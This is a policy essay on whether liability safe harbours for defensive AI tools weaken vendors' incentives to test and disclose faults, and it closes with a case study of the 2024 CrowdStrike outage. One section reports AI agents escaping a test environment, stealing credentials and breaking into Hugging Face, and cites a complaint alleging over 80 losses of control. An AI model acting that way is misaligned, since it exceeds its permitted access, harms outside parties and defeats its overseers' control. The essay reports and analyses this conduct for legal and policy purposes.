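# Liability safe harbours for defensive AI and vendors' incentives to test and disclose

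## Defensive AI, assurance and what vendors are liable for today

A liability safe harbour is a legal rule that reduces or removes a company's liability for harm if the company meets stated conditions. American legislators have written such rules for sellers of anti-terrorism technology, businesses that follow a recognised security standard and businesses that share information about cyber threats. Similar rules could cover defensive AI, meaning AI that protects computer systems by finding vulnerabilities, detecting intrusions, repairing software or responding to attacks. Supporters expect this protection to bring useful tools into service sooner. Critics expect a company that no longer pays for its mistakes to spend less on finding them and to disclose less about the ones it finds. Who is right depends largely on how these tools fail and what their vendors would have to pay without a safe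 harbour.

Google's AI agent CodeMender, for example, looks for security flaws in code with several techniques, including fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input until something breaks. When it finds a flaw, it builds a working attack to prove that the flaw is real. According to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*, it does this in an environment that the customer manages. It then writes a patch. Google DeepMind (2025) said at CodeMender's launch that automatic checks test whether the patch fixes the root cause and breaks nothing else, and that only patches that pass go to human review.

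Google has given different accounts of who reviews and applies CodeMender's patches. In October 2025, when the tool was still a research project, SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted DeepMind as saying that human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Google Cloud now tells customers that their own developers review, approve and apply the patches. But *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), given to a House subcommittee by the head of Google's threat intelligence group, describes agents like CodeMender that generate, validate and apply patches automatically. Joyce counted removing the "human bottleneck" as a benefit because, she said, attackers now use AI to exploit newly disclosed flaws before defenders can patch them. The difference matters a great deal for liability, because a customer whose developer approved a bad patch shares the blame for it, while a fault in a patch that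 nobody approved is easier to trace to the vendor.

### How a defensive tool does harm

Assurance is the work that gives people reason to trust a tool. It consists of testing, staged release, outside audit, monitoring after release and disclosure of faults. Different failures require different parts of this work.

The hardest failure to notice is a missed flaw. The tool scans the code, reports nothing serious, and an intruder gets in through a flaw it overlooked. A vendor can estimate how often this happens by planting known flaws in test code and counting how many the tool misses, or by hiring outsiders to attack a system the tool has cleared. A customer can try the tool on its own code before buying, but the trial shows only what the tool found, so the customer does not see the misses until someone exploits one.

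Blocking legitimate traffic is much easier to notice. A tool that responds to intrusions might mistake a burst of payments for an attack and cut off the payment server. A customer could catch most such errors itself by running the tool for some weeks in a mode that raises alarms without acting on them. But a few weeks will probably not include rare events, such as a year-end surge or an emergency.

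A patch can also break the system it was meant to protect. Regression tests (checks that the software still does what it did before) catch many of these cases, and installing the patch on a few machines first limits the damage from the rest. The customer of a tool like CodeMender can read the patch and run its own tests, but it cannot tell how often the vendor's patches have caused problems at other companies, or whether the next version of the underlying model will perform as well as the one in the trial.

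The last failure is an agent that acts outside its permitted scope. In July 2026, agents running on test versions of OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent incident* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, stole login credentials and used further weaknesses to enter Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing these models, not selling them for defence, so the incident does not show how often products like CodeMender fail. But defensive agents need similar skills, and their owners often give them wide access on purpose.

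The relevant assurance for an agent is tight limits on its permissions, live monitoring and a tested way to stop it. A buyer can inspect the permissions but has little chance of seeing the vendor's record of past escapes, and even a state with legal powers may struggle to obtain it. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and alleges that the company sent back mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. According to his complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, a figure no customer had.

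Vendors already have a commercial reason to prevent failures that buyers would notice on their own systems during a trial. That incentive is much weaker for silent or rare failures and for harm to people outside the contract, so the threat of a lawsuit matters most in those cases.

### What a plaintiff can sue for

In the United States, a customer's first route to compensation is its contract with the vendor. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's total liability, often at about a year's fees, and exclude lost profits. The outage that followed a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 tested one such cap.

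Vendors can also be liable outside the contract under tort, the law of civil wrongs. The most general tort claim is negligence, which covers harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the vendor owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the damage. Each step is difficult with defensive AI. When a tool misses an attack, a criminal did the immediate harm, and the plaintiff has to show that a careful vendor's tool would have stopped it. Reasonable care is also hard to define for a new kind of product. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for strict liability partly because current law holds AI developers liable only if they omit well-established precautions that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the harm. Few such precautions exist in a young industry.

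Product liability would be easier on plaintiffs because, in its strict form, it makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product however careful the manufacturer was. Whether AI software is a "product", rather than a service or a form of expression, is disputed. The label matters because it brings in a well-developed body of law that some consider highly punitive, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In an early ruling in 2025, a federal trial court in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI over a 14-year-old who killed himself after using its chatbot, but only so far as the claims concerned defects in the app. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects courts not to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making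 companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). He adds that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

Even a plaintiff with a good tort claim may be blocked by the economic loss rule. Under this rule, which most states apply in some version, a plaintiff usually cannot recover in tort for financial loss unless there was also injury to a person or damage to property other than the product itself. The US Supreme Court gave the classic reasoning in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about defective ship turbines. It reasoned that when a product damages only itself, the buyer has lost the benefit of a bargain, which is a matter for contract law. The rule can also bar claims by plaintiffs who had no contract with the defendant. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost trade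 because of a huge gas leak nearby but had suffered no injury or property damage. Most harm from a cyber incident consists of lost revenue, recovery costs and staff time, which is the kind of loss the rule excludes. Courts disagree about whether destroyed data counts as property.

One of two important ways past these barriers is to show gross negligence, meaning carelessness so extreme that it approaches recklessness. Many states refuse to enforce a liability cap for a grossly negligent company. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a New York case, the defendant's position was close to that of a defensive AI vendor. It monitored fire alarms, its dispatcher disregarded signals from a Manhattan skyscraper, and the building burned. The state's highest court held that the company could not rely on its contract to limit its liability if a jury found gross negligence.

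The other exception is fraud. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a supplier of helicopter clutches had issued false certificates that its parts met the approved specification, and California's Supreme Court held that the economic loss rule did not bar the fraud claim. A vendor that lies about its test results therefore risks liability far above its contract cap. But because lying about tests is riskier than saying little about them, the exception may also lead cautious lawyers to advise vendors to publish less. Some states also treat deliberate concealment as fraud, which weakens the case for that advice but does not eliminate it.

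A vendor's liability also depends on who sues. A customer is bound by the liability cap in its contract. A third party, such as a patient of a hospital that runs the tool, never agreed to the cap but must sue in tort and faces the economic loss rule. A regulator faces neither obstacle. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive trade practices, and states have similar laws. California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16, 2026, relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. It seeks a court order, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation.

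A rough calculation with invented figures shows the combined effect of these rules. A vendor charges a hospital $300,000 a year, with liability capped at one year's fees. A bad patch takes the hospital's systems down for two days, costing the hospital $9 million and clinics that depend on its systems $2 million. One patient suffers an injury worth $1 million in damages. If the hospital recovers its full $300,000, the clinics recover nothing, and the patient has an even chance of proving negligence, the vendor can expect to pay $800,000 of the $12 million loss, or about 7%. That share is its baseline liability, the part of the harm it could expect to pay for with no safe harbour in place. If the vendor was grossly negligent, the cap no longer applies and the patient's case becomes strong, so its expected payment rises to about $10 million, or 83%.

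The difference between the two figures matters more than either figure. A new safe harbour may have little liability left to remove for ordinary mistakes in business software. It would mainly affect claims for bodily injury, suits by regulators, and claims over the reckless conduct for which current law removes the vendor's protection.

### When an AI agent does the harm

These rules developed around human defendants and fit AI agents badly. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised, but nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not look to bring a charge under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at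 Rimon Law, still sees a possible case, because after a second or third incident a company could hardly claim it did not know its agents behaved this way.

Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told a Senate subcommittee at the end of September 2026 that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee", the published accounts of the summer's incidents would read like an indictment with a confession attached. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. American law has no settled equivalent for software agents, and it is unclear how to divide blame between a model's developer and its deployer, the organisation that runs it and gives it instructions. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston sees a gap in present law, which might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something that would count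 as a crime if a person did it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Some lawyers are less worried. Ohm himself thinks the common law is flexible enough to cope with new situations, though he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that courts need not always look inside the model. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the circumstances. That reasoning should apply fairly well to an agent that breaks into a stranger's server, but less well to a tool that misses an attack, because even a carefully built tool misses some.

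The Trump administration is relying on this uncertain law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that the best guarantee of safety is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". He objected that the leading laboratories were instead asking for liability shields or antitrust waivers (Uren, 2026, *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, agrees that existing liability law would work better than new rules. On October 9 the administration's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found legal experts doubtful that current law is adequate, as there are few precedents on who pays for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful a developer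 must be. Some members of Congress have responded with bills that would extend developers' liability, while others want to limit it.

The administration wants to rely on liability law, most of which is state law, to deal with companies' own runaway agents. Yet its policy framework of March 2026 recommended that states should not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully, as Tran (2026) explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. The two positions are compatible because they cover different situations, but a real case could easily involve both, for instance if a criminal hijacked a defensive agent and turned it on its owner.

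### Forms of protection

A liability shield is any legal protection from liability. A safe harbour is a shield with entry conditions, the things a company must do to earn it. Shields work in at least five ways.

| Form | Effect on a claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The claim fails at the outset | The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 barred suits over threat data that companies shared in the way it prescribed |
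| Affirmative defence | The defendant wins, or pays less, if it raises and proves certain facts | In Ohio, a company with a security programme that fits a recognised framework can defeat certain data-breach claims |
| Cap on damages | The claim succeeds, but only up to a limit | The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits what sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology pay to the insurance they must carry |
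| Federal override of state law | The state rule behind the claim no longer applies | The March 2026 White House framework, if Congress enacted it, would do this for third parties' misuse of AI |
| Regulator's promise not to penalise | The agency holds back; others may still sue | The Justice Department has a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research |

The forms differ in cost as well as reach. Immunity can end a case in its first weeks, while a company with an affirmative defence may have to go through much of a lawsuit, including handing over internal documents, before it can prove that it qualifies. That process is expensive for the vendor, but it is also one of the few ways outsiders learn how a vendor tested its product. Legislators can also use immunity to bring out information by granting it only to companies that accept outside audits and publish the findings, though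 this depends on the audits being genuine. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes this exchange as a "carrot" for openness.

Four questions apply to each of these protections. The first is who is protected, and from which claims. The second is what a company must do to qualify, and whether anyone checks. The third is how adoption changed compared with what would have happened without the protection. This comparison matters because defensive AI is already spreading without a special shield. For example, the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, points to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave security partners early access to its Mythos model and they used it to find and patch thousands of flaws. The fourth question is whether vendors looked harder or less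 hard for faults once they were protected, and whether they told anyone what they found.

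## How a liability shield changes what a vendor spends on testing

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost of an accident. Critics of safe harbours expect protected vendors to behave this way. Whether they would depends on how much a vendor could still lose after a failure and on what the law requires in return for protection. A small model can quantify both.

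### Testing without protection

A vendor spends an amount x on testing its defensive tool. The tool fails seriously with probability p(x), which falls as the vendor tests more, and a failure causes harm H. The vendor pays a share s of that harm, which is its baseline liability. It also suffers a reputational loss R, mostly from customers who leave for competitors. The vendor chooses x to make its expected total cost as small as possible:

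x + p(x)(sH + R)

Suppose, with invented figures, that H is $100 million, R is $5 million and p(x) = 0.2/(1 + x), where x is in millions of dollars. An untested tool has a 20% chance of failing. The first $1 million of testing halves that chance, and each further million reduces it by less. The vendor stops testing when another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected losses, which happens here when 1 + x equals the square root of 0.2(sH + R).

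The best testing budget for society depends on all of the harm but not on R, because the customers one vendor loses mostly go to its rivals. That gives 1 + x = √20, so the budget is $3.47 million, at which the tool fails 4.5% of the time.

A vendor with a baseline liability of 10% has $15 million at stake. It spends $0.73 million on testing, which is far too little even without a shield, and its tool fails 11.5% of the time. An unconditional shield sets its liability, s, to zero and leaves only the $5 million reputational loss. The first dollar of testing then saves the vendor only one dollar, so it has no reason to test and the failure rate returns to 20%. The shield saves the vendor about $1.5 million and raises expected harm by about $8.5 million.

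### Adding an entry condition

Now suppose the law protects only vendors that spend at least $2 million on testing. A vendor that joins pays the $2 million and still has a one-in-fifteen chance of losing $5 million in reputation, so its expected cost is $2.33 million. The vendor with 10% liability has an expected cost of $2.46 million if it stays out, so it joins and raises its testing from $0.73 million to $2 million.

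The same law reduces testing by a vendor that would otherwise pay for all the harm. Without the law, that vendor would spend $3.58 million on testing, slightly more than the social ideal, because it counts its lost customers as well as the damage. With the law, it also joins the safe harbour and spends $2 million.

| Baseline liability | Testing with no protection ($m) | Testing with an unconditional shield ($m) | Testing with a safe harbour that requires $2m |
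|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 (stays out) |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0 | 2 |
| 40% | 2.00 | 0 | 2 |
| 83% | 3.20 | 0 | 2 |
| 100% | 3.58 | 0 | 2 |

The 7% row matches the vendor whose bad patch took down a hospital through an ordinary mistake, and the 83% row matches the same vendor if it was grossly negligent. For an ordinary mistake, the vendor expects to pay so little in court that protection isn't worth $2 million to it. If courts would hold it responsible for most of the harm, it takes the protection and tests less. In this example, the requirement raises testing only for vendors with a baseline between about 9% and 40%.

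Legislators cannot fix this simply by raising the testing requirement. With a 10% baseline, no vendor would accept a requirement above about $2.15 million, because staying out and risking the lawsuits would be cheaper. A requirement set at the social ideal of $3.47 million would attract only vendors whose baseline exceeds about 23%. The effect of a safe harbour therefore depends on both the entry condition and the baseline. Where the baseline is low, legislators have little to offer in exchange for better testing, and they would have to make the testing compulsory or raise the baseline first.

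### What extra adoption has to be worth

Supporters of a shield could reply that testing isn't the only thing that matters, since an organisation without the tool is exposed to attackers. Suppose each customer avoids $0.3 million in breach losses by using the tool, and the $100 million of harm from a failure falls evenly on 100 customers. Without a shield, the vendor with a 10% baseline produces a net benefit of $17.7 million, which is $30 million of avoided losses minus $0.73 million of testing costs and $11.5 million of expected harm.

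With an unconditional shield, each customer still avoids $0.3 million but now faces a 20% chance of losing $1 million, which leaves a net gain of $0.1 million. The tool would need about 177 customers to match the original benefit. Under the safe harbour that requires $2 million of testing, 85 would be enough. (These figures hold the spending choices fixed. A vendor with 177 customers would probably have more reputation to lose and might test a little.)

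It is hard to see where 77 extra customers would come from. If the vendor passed on everything the shield saved it, its price would fall by about $15,000 per customer, but each customer's expected loss after compensation would rise from about $104,000 to $200,000. A customer who understood this would be less willing to buy, so the shield increases adoption mainly if customers misjudge the risk or if the vendor had been refusing to sell at all. A vendor that fears one ruinous judgment could realistically refuse to sell.

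The result also depends on how dangerous it is to go without the tool. If each customer avoided $1 million in breach losses instead of $0.3 million, the unconditional shield would need only about 110 customers to break even. This is the strongest case for a shield, and it relies on an estimate of how many breaches the tool prevents.

Liability can also reduce adoption through prices. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compared three policies for ordinary software: making the vendor pay for customers' losses, making it pay for customers' patching costs, and imposing a government security standard. It focused on zero-day attacks, in which hackers exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch. In the short run, with software quality fixed, liability for losses did not improve social welfare. In the long run, it could raise both security investment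 and welfare, but only if zero-day attacks were sufficiently unlikely.

August's summary of the research, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, explains that a vendor that must compensate its users tends to set prices that limit their number. Wider use also has a downside in this model, because each user who fails to patch makes attacks more likely for everyone else.

This gives some support to limiting liability for losses, but not to a shield that removes liability and puts nothing in its place. August and Tunca found that a security standard can be the best policy when zero-day attacks are rare, and that making the vendor share patching costs is best when such attacks are common and patching is not too expensive. Attackers' use of AI to search for flaws has probably brought conditions closer to the second case. A defensive tool also differs from the software in their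 model, because a new user of a good tool may make others safer.

### Standards and liability together

Safe harbours treat a security standard and the threat of a lawsuit as substitutes, whereas Steven Shavell's classic analysis, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), treats them mainly as complements. Shavell assumes that companies differ in how much harm they could cause, and that each company knows its own figure while the regulator knows only how the figures are distributed across the industry.

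Under these conditions, a uniform standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability lets each company act on what it knows about itself, but it is weak when victims might not sue or the company could not pay. A company with assets y that faces a suit with probability q behaves as if the harm h were only q times the smaller of h and y. The share s in the vendor's problem is a simpler version of this discount that also accounts for contract caps and legal barriers.

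Shavell concluded that using both regulation and liability is usually best. The regulator sets a fairly low standard as a floor, and the fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies above it. In an example from his working paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), an accident could cause $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, depending on the company. If regulation acts alone, the best standard requires $86 of care. If companies also face liability, have $80,000 in assets and can expect a suit 90% of the time, the best standard drops to $70. Only companies that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm need that standard, because the rest already spend more. But if companies have only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the best standard goes back up to $86 and liability adds nothing.

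A company able to cause $100,000 of harm spends about $89 on care when it must meet the $70 standard and also faces liability. If meeting the standard gave it a safe harbour from liability, it would spend only $70, and an accident would become more than six times as likely. Shavell noted that, as a general legal principle, companies that satisfy regulations can still be sued. A safe harbour removes that possibility.

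In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and administrative costs. For defensive AI, these factors conflict. Vendors know far more about their tools than any regulator does, which favours liability. But victims of a missed attack may never learn that the tool should have caught it, and some vendors are small start-ups that may be unable to pay for the harm, which favours regulation.

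*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of American nuclear operators, as a model of how caps can encourage companies to adopt rigorous safety practices voluntarily. But reactor operators need a federal licence and must meet its safety rules whatever their liability, so it is difficult to credit the cap with their precautions. Kierans and colleagues also point out that a cap does not limit the harm itself.

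### Can the market do the work instead?

An unconditional shield reduces spending on testing most when R, the vendor's reputational loss from a failure, is small. If R were $50 million, the vendor would spend $2.46 million on testing with the 10% baseline liability and $2.16 million with no liability, so a shield would have little effect. If R were $0.5 million, a shield would cut testing spending from $0.45 million to zero.

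In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, one of the main texts in the debate over whether manufacturers should be liable to their customers at all, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that liability should be credited only with the safety it adds to what markets and regulators already produce. Market pressure can be strong. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982, and Audi's sales dropped by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own. Researchers had studied several widely sold products and found no measurable gain in safety from product liability. Victims and defendants together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim.

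The adoption calculation leaves out legal expense. At a dollar of legal expense for each dollar of compensation, including it would lower the number of customers the unconditional shield needs from 177 to about 166, which matters but doesn't change the overall conclusion.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that the evidence was far too thin for such a large conclusion. They described it as largely anecdotes about falling sales, some inconclusive studies and a little economic theory. They also pointed out that Polinsky and Shavell were questioning every ground on which a customer could sue a manufacturer, including negligence, although many readers might assume they were questioning only strict liability. Goldberg and Zipursky argued that little law would survive if lawmakers abolished every body of law that lacked statistical proof of its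 benefits.

This disagreement is partly about the burden of proof and partly about what the law is for. Goldberg and Zipursky hold that a person wrongfully injured by a company should be able to hold it to account, whether or not the lawsuit makes the next product safer. Polinsky and Shavell explicitly leave fairness out of their analysis. The vendor's problem above leaves it out too, since it treats $1 million of harm as the same loss whether it falls on the vendor or on a clinic that never bought the tool. Someone who cares about redress has a reason to oppose a shield even if testing does not change.

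For defensive AI, though, we need not settle the whole debate, because Polinsky and Shavell also describe where their own argument fails. Market pressure is weak when harm is rare, hard to trace or concealed, and when a product has too few buyers for the press and regulators to notice. It does not protect strangers at all, because they were never customers and cannot take their business elsewhere. Polinsky and Shavell's argument therefore has force for a botched update, but much less for a missed flaw or an injured patient. Buyers can also punish a company for a fault its products may not have, as they did with Audi, whose sudden acceleration a government study later blamed on drivers.

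Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, draws a similar distinction after reviewing the economic literature since then. Liability generally matters more for accidents that hurt outsiders than for accidents that hurt customers, though the results for customers are mixed. The less buyers can tell about a product's safety, the further the maker's care tends to fall below the best level, and the more liability can improve it.

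A vendor that publishes a fault invites lawsuits and loses customers. A liability shield removes the threat of lawsuits, which should make disclosure easier, but the vendor still loses customers, and outsiders lose the records that lawsuits bring out. Market pressure can only replace liability if people hear about the failures, so a safe harbour that relies on it should require disclosure as a condition of entry.

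### When the vendor buys its model from someone else

Many defensive tools run on a general-purpose model that another company built. That raises the question of whose testing the entry condition should cover.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it. They found that a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe. In a simplified version of their model, the two companies equally split revenue of $2 per unit of safety in the final product, and each pays, in dollars, the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each adds 0.5, for a total of 1. If a regulator requires the specialist's final product to reach 0.9, the developer can stop investing, because the specialist still earns a small profit when it supplies all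 0.9 itself. Total safety falls from 1 to 0.9, while the developer's profit rises from $0.75 to $0.90. Setting suitable standards for both companies avoids the problem.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfire in a model that includes several competing specialists, describes in more detail how they bargain over fees, and bases costs on how AI systems improve with more data. In that model, minimum standards raise total investment or leave it unchanged, though strict ones cut profits and may slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. In both models, the developer's incentives differ from everyone else's. Tsoy concludes that the developer may invest too little because its fees do not capture all the value of a safer AI model.

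Both papers concern compulsory standards, whereas a vendor can decline a safe harbour. Even so, a safe harbour that requires only the vendor to test could lead the developer, which has the most control over the model, to do less than before. The vendor's tests would be a poor substitute if the vendor could not see how the developer trained the model or when the model changed.

### What the simple model leaves out

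The vendor in the example can always pay what it owes, but many vendors could not. Whether the law made it liable for 10% of the harm or all of it, a start-up with only $8 million to lose, including its reputation, would spend $0.26 million on testing. It would also refuse the safe harbour that requires $2 million, because bankruptcy already limits its losses and the extra protection is worth little. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, cites strong evidence of this problem from environmental liability and argues that compulsory insurance can help, because a risky vendor then pays higher premiums before any accident happens. But insurance brings back moral hazard unless the insurer checks what the vendor does, and Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes helped clients avoid liability through superficial compliance.

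Outsiders also cannot easily observe how well a vendor tests, so a law has to require something visible, such as a certificate or a written programme. If $0.5 million of paperwork satisfies the auditor, the vendor's total expected cost is $1.5 million, compared with $2.33 million if it tests properly. It will choose the paperwork, and its tool will fail as often as under an unconditional shield.

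Vendors may also be wrong about their own tools. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the risks, and the regulator cannot see what they believe. Charging developers for the harm then doesn't lead them to test the right amount. In the vendor example, if a vendor with full liability thinks its tool is half as likely to fail as it really is, it spends $2.24 million on testing instead of $3.58 million.

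Optimism also makes the safe harbour less effective. An equally optimistic vendor with a 10% baseline would spend just $0.22 million and decline to join, because it thinks it needs little protection. A voluntary scheme could therefore miss the vendors whose testing most needs to improve. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator first decide whether a product needs a limited trial, then use the results to approve or withdraw it. The regulator can do this without knowing the developer's beliefs, but it needs the power to block a product.

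Customers can be careless too. A hospital might ignore the tool's warnings or give an agent far more access than it needs, and full vendor liability would partly insure the hospital against its own neglect. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, analyses this problem for AI that acts as a doctor, where the patient may not follow the advice. If the records separate the AI's errors from the patient's conduct, making the developer pay for the AI's errors works well. If they do not, the same payment that deters the AI's errors also protects the careless patient, and the best rule could be anything from no liability to a safe harbour, depending on the case. The developer can also design the records on which its liability will later depend. Vendors of defensive agents similarly control most of the logs, so requiring them to keep good logs may be more useful than requiring them to spend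 a given sum.

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models the liability of a customer, a bank that gets access to a powerful AI model before attackers do and uses it to find and repair flaws in its software. The more liable the bank is for breaches, the harder it works during this head start. Partial liability can still be best, because attackers who expect the bank to repair its flaws hurry to find them first, and the bank may spend more on extra defence than it saves in harm. The best level of liability stays the same or rises as the head start gets longer. A government that gave defenders early access and shielded them from liability would therefore weaken their incentive to use that access.

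Finally, several vendors may build on the same model, so one weakness could disable many tools on the same day. When one hospital's systems go down, ambulances can go elsewhere, but not when every hospital in the region has the same fault. The harm then grows faster than the number of customers, and neither the vendor's expected payment nor the adoption calculation reflects that. Tsoy explicitly sets catastrophic risks aside. A safe harbour could make such failures more likely if it led every vendor to run the same approved tests, because a fault that got past one vendor's tests would probably get past the others'.

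## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024: a defensive tool protected by contract

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose main product, Falcon, detects and blocks attacks on its customers' computers. On July 19, 2024, a faulty Falcon update crashed millions of Windows machines around the world. CrowdStrike's own contracts, not a statute, limited what it owed for the damage, and it did not have to meet any testing standard to get this protection. The outage is also a good test of whether reputation can replace liability, because the failure was obvious to customers.

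### How one file crashed the machines

Falcon runs a program called a sensor on each protected computer. Part of the sensor works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor almost everything and where a fault crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike tests new versions of the sensor at length and submits them to Microsoft for certification. Between releases, it sends out small files of detection rules so that the sensor can recognise new kinds of attack without new code.

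One of these rule files caused the outage. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the rules as configuration data, separate from the AI models that also run on the sensor. AI therefore did not cause the crash, but a vendor could easily use the same fast channel to send changes written by AI.

The fault dated from February 2024, when a new sensor version added a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because every rule CrowdStrike tested, and the first few it sent to customers, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value.

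On July 19 CrowdStrike released two more rules of this type, one of which looked for a specific value in the 21st field. A checking program called the Content Validator approved the file because it too assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. When the sensor applied the rule, it tried to read a 21st value that did not exist. It had no check against reading past the end of the list, so it read memory outside the list and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand.

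CrowdStrike released the file to its customers all at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not fix the machines that had already crashed. If it had first sent the file to a single test machine, or to 1% of customers, it would probably have found the fault within minutes.

CrowdStrike had tested the new rule type by hand and with 12 automated test cases, put it through a stress test, and released several earlier rules without trouble. But the tests and earlier rules all used a wildcard in the same place, and nobody ran the July 19 file on a real machine before release.

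### Who paid

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Parametrix, a company that insures against technology outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies directly lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It estimates that it lost $550 million in revenue and extra costs, and saved $50 million on fuel.

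CrowdStrike's standard contract left nearly all such losses with the customer. In *CrowdStrike's Terms* (2024), Elizabeth Burgin Waller, a lawyer at Woods Rogers, explained that the terms limited a customer's recovery to the fees it had paid, even for lost revenue or downtime.

Delta's separate agreement with CrowdStrike, dated June 2022, also capped liability. A lawyer for CrowdStrike argued that the company owed Delta less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). That is under 2% of Delta's net loss, compared with the 7% baseline in the invented hospital example.

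Insurance covered some of the rest, though customers had bought most of that insurance themselves. Under its cyber policy, United Airlines had to absorb the first $50 million of its losses. One of its insurers, Homesite, sued, arguing that the airline had already recovered money from third parties and was trying to collect twice (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). United responded with its own suit and says that all its other cyber insurers paid (Insurance Business, 2026, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*).

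CrowdStrike has paid much less. For the quarter to April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that its settlement offers to customers were too small to be material and that its insurance would cover them entirely. Its other expenses from the outage, mostly legal and professional fees, came to $18 million that quarter after insurance, a little over 1% of its quarterly revenue.

### Delta's attempt to get past the cap

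Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. A breach of contract claim alone would probably have limited the airline to the capped amount, so most of its claims were attempts to avoid the cap. Delta Air Lines' *Complaint* (2024) alleges gross negligence, fraud, computer trespass, trespass to property, a defective product and deceptive business practices, as well as breach of contract. Delta's central allegation is that CrowdStrike would have seen the crash if it had tested the update on even one computer. Delta also says it had not enabled automatic updates and CrowdStrike pushed the file onto its machines anyway.

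CrowdStrike moved to dismiss the case, relying on the contract's liability cap and on Georgia's version of the economic loss rule, which stops a customer from turning a breach of contract into a tort claim. According to ch-aviation, an aviation news service, it also argued that the contract authorised it to update Delta's systems.

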